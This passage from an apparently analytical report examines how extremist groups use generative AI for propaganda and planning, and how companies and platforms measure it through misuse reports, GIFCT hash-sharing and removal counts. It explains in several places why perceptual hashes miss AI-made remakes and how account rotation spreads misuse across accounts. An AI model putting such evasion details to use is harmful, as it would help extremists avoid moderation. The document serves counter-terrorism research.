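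To test for effects on violence, researchers could use a case-control study, a method epidemiologists use for rare diseases. They would compare what people convicted of terrorism offences had watched with what similar sympathisers who committed no offence had watched, and see whether AI-made material was more common among the convicted. Any link would be open to dispute, because people already moving towards violence may seek out more propaganda of every kind. Dated viewing histories would help show whether people watched the AI-made material before or after they turned towards violence.

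## What members and the groups themselves say

Former members can describe things that leave no trace in published propaganda, such as a chatbot drafting a statement or a commander refusing to let his men use one. Guides that groups write for their supporters also show what the groups want from AI and what they fear about it. But former members can misremember or distort what happened, and supporters may ignore the guides' advice.

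### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed testimony comes from Antonia Juelich's study *God has helped us, and so will AI*, which the University of Cambridge released on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They came from both of its main factions, the IS-aligned Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS. ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement had ended in 2024.

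The interviewees were not a random sample. Juelich, who had worked on the group for almost a decade, told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk took a lot of trust-building. She could interview only people who had left the group, survived and were willing to speak to her, so the interviews can show that a practice existed but not how common it was.

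Boko Haram members said foreign jihadists came to the camps from about 2023 to train selected commanders, with some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters at one session. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander recalled dozens of members gathered around a big screen, where he first saw OpenAI's logo. Members said both factions then set up AI teams, and ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts these at five to 20 people. The teams managed the accounts and paid subscriptions, and turned the chatbots' answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up the chain.

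The interviewees seem to have said much less about media work. Chow lists propaganda among the tasks AI helped with, and ASIS International mentions recruitment, but the findings HSToday describes in detail concern weapons, planning, security and reviews of past attacks. The factions' media staff may have had little use for AI, or commanders and technicians may not have known what the media staff were doing, which is plausible in a group that restricts access to its tools. Interviews with former media workers would help show which explanation is right.

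Memory is a problem too. How serious it is depends on when the interviews took place, and press accounts disagree about that. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. Someone who left in 2024 might have been recalling events from a few months or two years earlier. The commander who remembered the logo could place the workshop only in 2023 or 2024. Chow also reports AI use as late as mid-2025, which people who had left by 2024 could know about only second-hand.

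Former members also have reasons to distort their accounts. A man who fears prosecution may attribute the worst uses of AI to a specialist team he didn't belong to. Another may exaggerate the group's sophistication to make his story more interesting, especially to a researcher who studies technology.

Even so, members of two rival factions described similar teams and similar training, which had reached them through different contacts. Such matching descriptions are less likely to be invented than a single dramatic story. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Seized laptops or company records of the teams' accounts would be stronger corroboration. There is reasonably good evidence that the teams exist but less that they help the group, and Juelich did not measure how much AI improved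 the group's capabilities.

### Guidance for supporters

Al-Azaim, the outlet whose output fell after the arrests of 2025, publishes Islamic State Khorasan's English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*. Sara Harmouch, a terrorism scholar at George Washington University, writes in Asia Times that the magazine's June 2025 issue presented AI literacy as an individual religious duty. Harici's *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a religious obligation* compares this duty to prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, and jihadist ideologues often put defensive jihad in the same legal category. Al-Azaim later withdrew the label, reportedly after other jihadist groups ridiculed it, but kept the practical advice.

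By February 2026, when Politico reported on the magazine, its writers were urging readers to use AI "responsibly". Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026) summarises the advice as using chatbots for research and propaganda without giving away sensitive information that could expose the user. According to Newser's *ISIS Offshoot Wants Members to 'Responsibly' Tap Into AI* (2026), one issue opened with the slogan "AI is like fire" and then gave tips on using chatbots for religious messages. The writers assumed supporters would use AI for propaganda, and by "responsibly" they mostly meant securely, because they worried about what the tools might reveal to the police.

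The Soufan Center (2026) calls the Khorasan branch the first in IS to give followers guidance on AI. That seems to conflict with its *Terrorist Groups Looking to AI to Enhance Propaganda and Recruitment Efforts* (2024), which mentions a 2023 IS guide to using generative AI securely. That guide was probably the one Tech Against Terrorism traced to a pro-IS technical support group. If so, supporters were giving advice on AI about two years before a branch's magazine did, much as Broekaert and Clarke would expect.

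Avi Jager, of the AI safety company Alice, told Politico that the magazine's articles marked an ideological shift, because jihadist groups had been cautious about technologies like AI for years. The ridicule suggests that the shift was contested. The magazine also continued to struggle after endorsing AI. Basit and Mok counted only one issue, in June, between April and July 2025.

Al-Qaeda's supporters also produce guides. Harmouch attributes a 2024 chatbot guide to the al-Malahem Electronic Army, and its title closely matches that of the book MEMRI described. But she also found more sceptical discussion on channels linked to al-Qaeda, where some users argued that relying on AI for religious research showed ignorance. Militants warned that deepfakes could be used to infiltrate or manipulate their online discussions. In 2025 the pro-al-Qaeda Anaziat Foundation devoted six consecutive instalments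 of a series on the law of war to Arabic translations of Western strategic writing on AI, cyberwar and technological change. Several of the texts discussed whether AI changes the nature of war, and human will and endurance were recurring themes in the series.

Harmouch concludes that IS treats AI as something to master now, while parts of al-Qaeda's following fit it into a longer argument about how a weaker side outlasts a stronger one. She connects this difference to the movements' histories, as IS built a caliphate that it had to display and al-Qaeda planned for a war of attrition. The comparison is persuasive about what the two movements publish on AI, but it rests on a selection of texts rather than a count, and the al-Qaeda half depends heavily on one outlet's editorial choices. It is also a poor predictor of use, because Harmouch found both movements' networks using AI for propaganda,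 recruitment, security and planning. Al-Shabaab was translating its messages with AI while other al-Qaeda supporters debated the technology's religious merits.

### Far-right hostility to AI

White supremacists complain about AI far more than they praise it. Dean (2025), in *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, coded 850 Telegram posts and found 1,077 instances of engagement with generative AI, since some posts contained several. He classed 375 (35 per cent) as pessimistic and 91 (8 per cent) as optimistic.

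| Type of pessimism | Instances | Typical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to humanity | 199 | Governments will use AI for surveillance and a totalitarian state |
| Threat to the in-group | 114 | AI tools promote liberal views or are "programmed to erase white people" |
| Conspiratorial control | 62 | A secret elite, often described as globalist or Jewish, controls AI |

*Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, a study of groups in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, found the same imbalance. Only a handful of posts were positive, and some of those encouraged members to make their own images. Most of the discussion was about how governments and international bodies were using AI.

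The same people use AI anyway. By subtraction, about 450 of Dean's 1,077 instances were practical uses, which outnumbered the complaints. Dean explains the contradiction by noting that the complaints are about how governments and technology companies use AI. The optimists mostly welcomed news stories in which a chatbot had produced racist or antisemitic output.

Hostility to AI can also lead people to post AI content. Dean describes users who provoke a chatbot or image generator into output that looks anti-white, then post a screenshot as proof of bias. These posts often received hundreds or thousands of interactions. Under ISD's definition, such a screenshot would count as AI-assisted propaganda even though its message is that AI is the enemy. Dean's sample can't show how many white supremacists use or avoid AI, because it consists of posts about AI.

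In Britain the complaints centred on Grok. Active Patriot, one of the seven accounts that Sibley and Bowes followed, posted in October 2024 that he had used Grok to make his logo, adding "love Grok". But in May 2025, after the complaints from Britain First's leaders, the team running Tommy Robinson's account asked Elon Musk what had happened to Grok, because it had refused to write an article urging people to support Robinson. Commenters called the chatbot woke and hostile to white people, and some wrote that they had stopped using it.

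Sibley and Bowes think this could reduce Grok's use on the extreme right. Overall AI use might not fall, because some of the same commenters considered ChatGPT less biased. Some Grok images carry a "Grok" mark in the corner, so if users switched to a generator that left no mark, analysts would recognise fewer AI images even if the accounts posted just as many.

### Lost legitimacy, lost authenticity and lack of need

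Baele and Brace say the risk of losing legitimacy or authenticity could deter extremists from using generative AI. A group has legitimacy when its followers accept its right to speak for the cause. A preacher who lets a chatbot write his rulings puts that at risk. Material is authentic when it is what it appears to be, such as a leader's real voice or footage of a real battle. Once followers know that a group fakes some of its material, they may doubt the rest.

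Both fears exist among jihadists. The ridicule of al-Azaim's religious ruling and the al-Qaeda posts about ignorant scholars concern legitimacy, and the warnings about deepfakes concern authenticity. Yet many IS supporters make visibly artificial videos. The SpongeBob scenes and anime remakes that ISD found are hard to reconcile with al-Azaim's "responsible" use, and 404 Media reported that supporters have also used AI to recreate dead leaders on screen.

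These supporters risk less than an official outlet does. Viewers don't expect religious rulings from an anonymous teenager's TikTok account, and those who know that a leader is dead won't mistake his AI double for a new statement. If an official outlet faked a speech by a living leader, followers might question every later recording. The hazards therefore explain official media's restraint better than they explain supporters' behaviour. But supporters' youth and familiarity with the apps could also explain the difference, and no study has measured whether sympathisers think less of IS after seeing its supporters' AI videos.

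Neither hazard applies much to AI use that the audience can't see. A group that translates a human-written sermon with a model keeps the preacher's authority, and few readers will ask how the English version was made. If leaders do fear ridicule, they have a reason to limit AI to translation, research and editing, and to stay quiet about it. A group could then use AI heavily in private while appearing restrained in public.

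Thomas Hegghammer has suggested that jihadists don't appear to use generative AI because they lack an operational need for it. If he is right, private use should be rare as well. Juelich's interviews count against this for Boko Haram, whose leaders paid for subscriptions and set up teams. So does GNET's (2025) report that a user in a closed pro-IS chat room credited an AI model with translating an al-Naba reading. Baele's 2026 chapter calls extremist uses of AI "sporadic and disjointed", but it drew mainly on published cases, which would not have included the Boko Haram teams.

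The suggestion holds up better if limited to propaganda, since IS supporters already had more old films than platforms would let them show. Interviewees from Boko Haram described AI mainly as a way to solve military problems, which suggests that its leaders saw the greater need there. But groups also clearly need translation, which is a media task, especially if their translators have been arrested. Supporters on TikTok, meanwhile, want attention and jokes their friends will recognise, which have little to do with operational need.

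### How much use stays hidden

Juelich's interviews suggest that organised use can go unnoticed for roughly three years. Training began in about 2023, and the public learned of it in July 2026. Both factions probably already had their teams in July 2025, when Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism said he had not seen a big shift with AI. Hadley was describing what terrorists did on the internet, and he may have been right about that, because the teams worked in camps and on private accounts.

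The number of people involved was small, since one team in each of the two factions would total between ten and 40. ASIS International quotes Juelich's inference that similar training has probably reached other IS affiliates, because IS spreads technical skills across its branches, but her interviews covered only Nigeria. There is less evidence of hidden use in media work, mainly the chat-room translation, the United Nations report on al-Shabaab and guides that recommend chatbots for propaganda. Together these make some hidden use in translation and drafting almost certain, but they do not show whether it affects 2 per cent of items or half of them.

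The gap could be large for any one outlet. Suppose an outlet publishes 100 items a month, two with AI-generated pictures and 30 others that a model translated. An analyst looking for synthetic images would report a share of 2 per cent, while the outlet's own staff, using ISD's definition, would report 32 per cent. If the outlet then dropped the pictures after complaints from followers and had a model translate ten more of its 100 items, the analyst's figure would fall to zero while the true share rose to 40 per cent.

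Interviews can correct such errors only if researchers reach the right people. If a few trusted operators hold the accounts, most defectors will never have seen the tools in use. A former translator or video editor could reveal more about AI in propaganda than a dozen former fighters, though at best a year or two after the tools were used.

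## What AI companies and platforms can see

When an extremist media team translates its newsletter with a commercial chatbot, its readers may not know, but the company that runs the chatbot receives the original text, the translation, the time of the request and some account details. The company rarely learns whether the team published the translation, how much they changed it first, or how many people read it. A social media platform has the post, its view count and its removal date. But unless the file carries a watermark or an origin record, the platform can only estimate whether AI made it, and detectors make errors.

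AI companies and social media platforms also count different things. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented political news. Another operator, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used one Claude account while running about 300 fake social media accounts. The Bangladeshi case would be 29 times as large as the Emirati one in a count of banned AI accounts, but the Emirati network might well look larger on the social media platforms.

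### Extremists in the companies' misuse reports

Anthropic's report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Extremism has no category of its own. The report's summary of actors mentions state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals, but no terrorist movement.

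One case probably does involve an armed movement. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from context that an unnamed party in Yemen was the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia. The party had tried to use Claude to develop weapons software, so the case is not evidence about propaganda.

Another propaganda case is borderline under the definition of extremism. It involves the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement that was on the US list of terrorist organisations until 2012. Anthropic found that people connected with the movement, including at least four staff of its official media, were sharing an AI agent. They used it to impersonate a real activist in live conversations and to create synthetic Iranian spokespeople. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the network's accounts drew.

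OpenAI also publishes its findings as case studies, such as a Russian influence campaign or a Cambodian romance scam, which limits what anyone can count. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people behind such activity combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably based in Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. In such a case, OpenAI sees the prompts, another company sees the video and a third sees the audience.

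One of the few figures directly about extremists comes from Google, which told Australia's online safety regulator that it received 258 user reports of suspected terrorist or violent extremist deepfakes made with its Gemini models between April 2023 and February 2024. Google did not say how many it had confirmed. The figure is a poor estimate of how many such deepfakes existed, because it also depends on how many people saw one, guessed that Gemini had made it and knew where to report it.

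Reports on state propaganda show how much such reports can reveal about reach when the evidence is good. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users supplied content to Russian state media, and searched for that content in published material. One exact match, a Telegram post, had about 2,000 views, and other text was broadcast. But Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. In the Bangladeshi case, it counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories but could not identify all the channels that published them. ISD knew how many views the 150 TikTok videos it studied drew, but not how many other videos the makers had generated and discarded.

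State operators are also easier for a company to recognise. The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned repeatedly named their institutions in conversation, and the China-linked accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described their own security concerns. A teenager making propaganda may ask an app only for a cartoon character in a desert, which gives the company almost nothing to distinguish him from other fans of the cartoon.

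### Why few reported cases need not mean little use

Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse." These cases leave out routine use, as do the case reports of monitoring groups. A supporter who has a chatbot translate one al-Naba editorial a week may never appear in a threat report even if the company bans him.

Suppose 1,000 supporters use AI for propaganda, and 200 of them use one company's service. If the company recognises a tenth of those 200 as extremists and writes up one in twenty of them, its report contains one case. The next year 1,500 supporters use AI for propaganda, but only 100 use this service because the rest have moved elsewhere. The company recognises ten and probably writes up none, even though total use has grown by half.

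Some of the tools that supporters move to are open models, which leave no company log when they run on the user's own computer. One IS supporter credited Whisper, one of these models, with the subtitles on an al-Naba reading. If he ran it himself, OpenAI would have no record of that work. Other requests go to companies that don't publish threat reports, or to image filters inside an editing app, where the user may never type anything revealing.

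Even paid accounts used by extremists can stay out of public reports for years. Juelich's interviewees described Boko Haram teams that paid for chatbot subscriptions, so the AI companies presumably had records of the accounts. The public learned about the teams from former members. The companies may have banned some of the accounts without announcing it, or may not have known whose they were.

Refused attempts to make propaganda are also hard to count. Europol observes that most AI tools refuse to produce illegal content, which implies that some would-be propagandists try these tools, fail and leave. Their attempts show demand for AI propaganda but don't add to its output. A company that reports only the operations it disrupted would miss these attempts, while one that reports every refused request would also count requests from novelists, researchers and curious teenagers.

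### Hash-sharing and the GIFCT database

Platforms share a record of known terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), though they did not build the record to measure output. Four technology companies founded the non-profit in 2017, and it also funds the research network GNET. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), seven companies joined in 2025, including TikTok and Anthropic. X, a founding member, left to concentrate on its own trust and safety work. GIFCT ended the year with 39 members.

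When a member company finds a terrorist video on its service, it computes the video's hash, a digital fingerprint that can't be turned back into the video. If the video meets GIFCT's rules, the hash goes into the database without any user data. When someone uploads a copy to another member's platform, that platform computes the copy's hash, finds the match and can send the item to a human reviewer. Each company applies its own rules, and a match does not automatically trigger removal. TikTok, where ISD found most of the AI-made jihadist videos it identified, is not on GIFCT's list of members that use the database or are connecting to it.

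The distinct items in the table are different pictures, videos or documents. The database holds about six hashes for each.

| Year | Hashes | Distinct items | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.1 million | 370,000 | 280,000 | 90,000 |
| 2024 | 2.3 million | 408,000 | 330,000 | 78,000 |
| 2025 | 2.4 million | 408,000 | 329,000 | 79,000 |

Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, yet the number of distinct items did not change. Companies also remove hashes, for example when a review finds that an item breaks the inclusion rules or when a company no longer keeps the original file (GIFCT, 2025). The total is additions minus removals, and GIFCT does not publish the two separately for distinct items, so the unchanged total does not show that extremists made nothing new that year. The database held 12,000 fewer videos in 2024 than in 2022, probably because of such removals.

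Hash totals also reflect how many versions of a file circulate. A killing that attackers filmed in Udaipur, India, in June 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, which is 5 per cent of the database and nearly as many as members added in all of 2025.

The database does not record whether AI made an item. Its labels describe the type of behaviour, the attack that an item came from, or a link to a group on the United Nations sanctions list. Among hashes with a behaviour label, the share for recruitment and instruction rose from 5.27 per cent at the end of 2024 to 6.29 per cent a year later. Based on the rounded totals, the number of these hashes grew by roughly a quarter, from about 110,000 to 139,000. The growth might reflect more recruitment material, more versions of old material or one company uploading its backlog. An AI label would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, but researchers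 could use it to check whether AI-made items accounted for much of the rise.

The database's entry rules also leave out some material. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), an item must come from a group on the United Nations list, come from the perpetrator of an attack that triggered GIFCT's emergency procedure, or fit a behavioural category such as an attacker's manifesto or a branded terrorist publication. The unbranded videos that young supporters make fit these rules less easily than official releases, although a member company could still submit one for glorifying an attack.

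In the GIFCT policy paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Saltman and Gilmour (2025) drew on an online discussion with 40 researchers, practitioners, company staff and United Nations participants, and on conversations with AI companies. They list documented uses, including AI images in publications linked to IS, racist pop songs connected with the British riots of 2024, and deepfakes in Indonesia that reanimated the Bali bombers to call for attacks. They class better propaganda as a more common use that is less likely to cause physical harm, and weapons as a rarer but more dangerous one. This ranking is plausible, but the paper contains no counts to support it.

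Saltman and Gilmour also explain why GIFCT has no particular need for an AI label. Its purpose is to stop harmful content "agnostic of how the content was generated", and a platform that bans IS propaganda will remove a poster whether a person or a model drew it. This makes sense for moderation, but it gives the companies with the best view of the material little operational reason to record whether AI made it, which is what researchers need to know. Saltman and Gilmour do recommend research comparing extremists' use of AI with similar activity using other tools.

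### Why altered copies are hard to match

The simplest type of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which summarise what a picture looks like, such as its pattern of light and dark. Two pictures match if their summaries are similar enough. A copy still matches after small changes, such as those made when an app compresses a video, but not if it looks very different from the original. Saltman and Gilmour give the example of Christchurch attack footage edited to place cartoon characters over the victims. A remake that a model draws from scratch may share only its story with the original, in which case a perceptual hash would not match it.

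A platform can accept looser matches, but then it also flags unrelated pictures. If one innocent upload in a million matches by accident and users upload 300 million items a day, reviewers receive 300 false matches daily. If a looser setting raises the rate to one in 100,000, they receive 3,000. Many correct matches are also legitimate, since news programmes and researchers reuse IS footage. Tech Against Terrorism gives this dependence on context as one reason databases of terrorist hashes are small compared with those for child sexual abuse material, which often contain millions of hashes.

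Hash matching has worked well against child abuse imagery partly because a limited set of pictures kept circulating. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, describe how this could change. In 2023 the US clearing house for reports of this imagery received a million reports in one day for the first time, because of one viral meme. Staff could cope because software grouped the copies. A million different AI-made images would be harder to group.

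Kelley and colleagues held day-long workshops with 43 trust and safety specialists, including one workshop on violent extremism. Participants expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first, and AI to strengthen the defenders later. These are informed expectations from 8 to 10 people in each field, and the researchers did not set out to measure how often extremists use AI. If the specialists are right, platforms will miss more AI-made items at first and catch more later, and outsiders could not infer from either change in enforcement figures what extremists were producing.

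It is also unclear how much content hash-sharing removes. When the database held 200,000 hashes, the Counter Extremism Project complained in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* that GIFCT gave no figure for the content they had identified or blocked. The database is now twelve times as large. GIFCT's account for 2025 gives the database's size, its labels and the percentage of hashes on which members had left feedback (2 per cent), but still no number of matches.

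### Removal counts and prevalence

Platforms' removal counts also depend on detection, though they may seem a better guide to output because each removal involves an item that somebody posted. Suppose extremists post 1,000 items a month on a platform that detects and removes 60 per cent of them. If a better classifier raises detection to 90 per cent, removals rise from 600 to 900. The platform's transparency report then shows a 50 per cent increase, though extremists posted as much as before. If they had cut their output to 800 items, removals would still have risen, to 720.

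A shift towards AI can lower the number of items a platform catches. Suppose the platform catches 90 per cent of ordinary items, many of which are known files, but only 30 per cent of new AI-made ones. If extremists post 1,000 items in each of two months but use more AI in the second, the platform will catch fewer items that month.

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items posted | 900 | 700 |
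| AI-made items posted | 100 | 300 |
| Ordinary items removed | 810 | 630 |
| AI-made items removed | 30 | 90 |
| Total removed | 840 | 720 |
| AI share of items posted | 10% | 30% |
| AI share of items removed | 3.6% | 12.5% |

Total removals fall by 14 per cent although output hasn't changed, and the AI share of removals is less than half the true share in both months. A platform could correct for this if it knew its detection rates. For example, 600 removals at a detection rate of 60 per cent and 900 at 90 per cent both imply 1,000 items. To estimate the rates, it would need reviewers to check a random sample of the posts its systems had left up.

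For its prevalence metric, Meta has reviewers label a random sample of content views, rather than posts, and reports how many in every 10,000 were of content that broke a given rule. This comes closer to measuring reach than a removal count does, because a video counts according to how often it was viewed, and one deleted before anyone saw it adds nothing. For terrorism on Facebook, Meta has usually published only a ceiling, such as no more than five views in 10,000, because its samples contain too few violating views for an exact figure.

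On a platform with 10 billion views a day, a ceiling of five violating views in 10,000 would allow up to 5 million a day, about as many as ISD's 150 AI videos drew altogether. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from one violating view in 10,000 to two, reviewers would have to label about 235,000 views in each period. If AI-made items drew a twentieth of the violating views, detecting a doubling in those alone would take twenty times as many labelled views.

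European authorities count what they ask companies to remove. Under the EU regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, a national authority can order a hosting company to take an item down within one hour. Companies that act on terrorist content must publish yearly figures, but the regulation does not require them to record whether AI made an item. Europol also refers items to hosting companies, which decide for themselves whether the items break their rules.

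Tech Against Terrorism's alert platform is narrower. It covers only material from listed terrorist organisations, which would usually exclude a supporter's anime clip. GIFCT accepts hashes of content at the web addresses the platform flags, so part of the shared database has the same restriction.

| Published figure | What it counts | Separates AI-made items? |
|---|---|---|
| 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025 (GIFCT) | Known terrorist and violent extremist files | No |
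| 61,412 referrals in 2025 (Europol and national authorities) | Suspected terrorist items reported to hosting companies | No |
| 10,000 web addresses in 30 days, autumn 2025 (Tech Against Terrorism) | Addresses with verified terrorist content | No |
| Views per 10,000 (Meta) | Views of content that breaks a rule | No |
| 63,682 videos in 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation) | Confirmed criminal videos of child sexual abuse | Yes, 3,440 |

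The last row comes from a different field, but it shows that the separation is practical. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* gives the total, and the charity's analysts have also counted the AI-made videos. If the total includes those videos, they were about 5 per cent of it, a calculation anyone can repeat next year.

### What companies could publish safely

Counter-terrorism staff have good reasons for secrecy. A company that explains how it recognised an extremist account helps others avoid detection, and publishing the details of a case can expose an investigation. Publishing counts carries much less risk, and Anthropic has done so for cybercrime. It analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and used a public catalogue of attack techniques to classify what their users did. A similar analysis for extremism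 could sort activity into a short list of tasks, such as translation, drafting, images, video and planning.

For AI companies, a useful minimum each quarter would be:

- the number of accounts banned for violent extremism, and the number of separate people or groups thought to be behind them, so that one person with 29 accounts counts once in the second figure;
- the number of those accounts used for each task on the list, and for each broad movement;
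- the number of accounts the company reviewed, and whether it found the banned ones through its own systems, a user report or a tip from another company or the police;
- the number of cases in which it found the output in public, with a rough band for views.

AI companies already have tools for the first steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse. To protect investigations, companies could publish their counts three months late and report any count below ten as "fewer than ten".

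For platforms, the minimum would be:

- the number of terrorist and violent extremist items removed, marked as AI-made, not AI-made or unknown, with the reason for the mark (a watermark, the user's label or a reviewer's judgement);
- the views those items drew before removal;
- an estimate of how many such items the platform misses, from a random sample;
- the date of any change in rules, detectors or staffing that could move the figures.

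Without the "unknown" category, reviewers under time pressure would record every doubtful item as human-made. GIFCT could add the same three-way mark to its database and publish how many distinct items members add and remove each year. It has been revising the database since its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* made recommendations on transparency and accuracy.

To link its data with that of platforms, an AI company could compute hashes of the images and videos it generated for accounts it later banned for extremism, and platforms could report how many copies they found and their total views. Some of this exchange already happens. Anthropic passes indicators from its cases to other companies, and it found a Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. The method would miss text, heavily edited files and everything extremists make on their own computers, so the result would be a lower bound. But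 it would trace AI-made propaganda from the request to the audience, which neither kind of company can do alone.

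## Indicators that could catch a slow change

Economists sort indicators by when they move. Applications to build new houses rise before construction does, which makes them a leading indicator. The number of people on company payrolls rises and falls with the economy, so it is a coincident indicator. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because it keeps rising after a recession ends.

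Tracking AI's effects on extremist propaganda would require leading, coincident and lagging indicators. Broekaert and Clarke observed that IS supporters usually try a technology before the group's official media approve it, so a new AI format among supporters is a candidate leading indicator and official use a lagging one. Court cases and interviews with former members come later still. Boko Haram commanders were training with chatbots about three years before the public heard of it. Wells suggests another candidate, the number of ordinary people using a technology. Terrorists were slow to take up cryptocurrency while its use worldwide was also growing slowly, whereas some AI companies already had hundreds of millions of users by 2025.

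These labels are guesses. Nobody has yet seen AI cause a surge in a violent movement's propaganda output, so nobody knows which measure would change first. Economists, by contrast, can check a leading indicator against decades of recessions.

### How a drifting baseline hides growth

Suppose a network of supporter outlets publishes 100 items a quarter, and its output then grows by 10 per cent every quarter. An alarm set to sound when a quarter's total is at least 15 per cent above the previous quarter's would never sound, even though the network would be publishing more than twice as much after eight quarters.

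| Quarter | Items | Rise on previous quarter | Rise on average of previous four | Rise on quarter 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 26% | 114% |

The alarm fails because its baseline rises with the output. Averaging the previous four quarters smooths out odd months but has the same flaw. If output grows steadily by 10 per cent a quarter, it is always 26 per cent above that average, so an alarm set at 30 per cent would never sound. If output is instead compared with quarter 0, the original 15 per cent alarm sounds in the second quarter.

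People who follow extremist channels every day can miss a slow change too. Growth of 10 per cent a quarter is about 3 per cent a month, which no one would notice by eye. Adam Hadley may well have been right in 2025 that there had been no big shift, but an analyst who compares each month only with the one before would reach the same conclusion even while output was doubling.

Official IS output in 2015 would be useless as a fixed baseline because that output had collapsed years before ChatGPT. A recent period of at least twelve months would be better, since it is long enough to average out campaigns and news events. Researchers also need to record the exact figure and what it covers. Wells put AI content at around 2 per cent of posts by British far-right accounts, apparently describing Sibley and Bowes's count, whose total is 1.3 per cent. A researcher who used 2 per cent as the baseline and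 later measured 1.9 per cent would report a slight fall, when the share had risen by almost half.

Sometimes the baseline has to change, for instance when a police raid closes half the outlets in a series. The safest course is to start a new baseline, state the reason, and keep calculating the old one alongside it. Lai and colleagues also note that some questions need more than one baseline. Propaganda, for example, needs one for the AI share and one for total output.

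### Seven indicators

No single measure covers volume, speed and adoption, but a long list would be hard to maintain and would produce more false alarms. This section therefore proposes seven indicators, all of which a small monitoring group could collect from public channels.

| Indicator | Likely timing | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to release | Leading | Hours from an event, or from the original text, to each version |
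| Languages per release | Leading | Languages in which each original appears within 14 days |
| Persistence of a new AI format | Leading | Months in which it appears, and how many unrelated people make it |
| Items per active producer | Coincident | Distinct items divided by producers who published that month |
| New outlets | Coincident | Outlets whose first post falls in the quarter, and how many last three months |
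| AI share in a fixed panel | Coincident | AI-made items divided by all items from the same channels |
| Use by official outlets | Lagging | Authenticated official releases made with AI |

Time from event to release would show whether AI lets propagandists reach an audience while it is still looking for news, as the account that posted an AI picture within three hours of the Southport attack did. The measure is weak for official claims of responsibility, because the delay may come from waiting for word from the attackers. The gap between an Arabic text and its translations is a better test, since little besides translation has to happen in between. The median gap should include texts that nobody translated, recorded as "over 30 days", because otherwise an outlet that stopped translating difficult texts would look faster. Moderation can also distort these measures, because if a platform deletes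 the first copy, the earliest one that researchers find may be a repost from the next day.

Counting the languages in each release would pick up translation work that image counts miss. One added language may only mean that the group has found a volunteer, but many added at once point more towards a model. The timing of the translations also helps, because a model can produce ten in an afternoon, while volunteers finish theirs days apart.

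The number of items per active producer can show whether output grew because more people were producing or because each person produced more. If 50 producers make four items each, the total is 200. A rise to 320 could come from 80 producers making four each, which suggests recruitment, or from the same 50 making 6.4 each, which suggests better tools. The average can also rise when less active producers quit. If ten producers make ten items a month and forty make one, the average is 2.8. If the forty stop, it jumps to 10, although nobody is working any faster. Researchers can avoid this error by following the same individuals over time. They also have to merge accounts that belong to one person and count each distinct video once, however many people repost it.

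The number of new outlets would show whether AI has made it easy enough for newcomers to start a media brand. But a name and a logo are easy to make, and banned outlets often return under new names, so a count of outlets still publishing after three months is harder to inflate. Researchers should date each outlet by its earliest post, so that finding older outlets through a more thorough search doesn't look like growth.

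Checking whether a format persists is the best guard against overreacting to a single striking case. Judging by Wells's findings, the AI newsreaders of 2024 would have failed this test. A workable rule might require a format to appear in at least five of six consecutive months, from at least three unrelated makers. The second condition matters because one enthusiast can keep a format going alone, as the creator behind three quarters of Criezis's images nearly did. Formats also spread on TikTok for reasons unconnected with extremism, so researchers should check whether football fans and pop fans have adopted and then dropped the same template.

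Use of generative AI by a group's official outlets would show that its leaders accept the technology, which would weaken religious and reputational objections among everyone below them. Official use will probably come late. It is also easy to undercount, because official media can translate with AI without visible signs, or to overcount, because impostors can fake official releases. Only authenticated items should count, and a count of zero should be reported as "no visible use".

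### Building the panel

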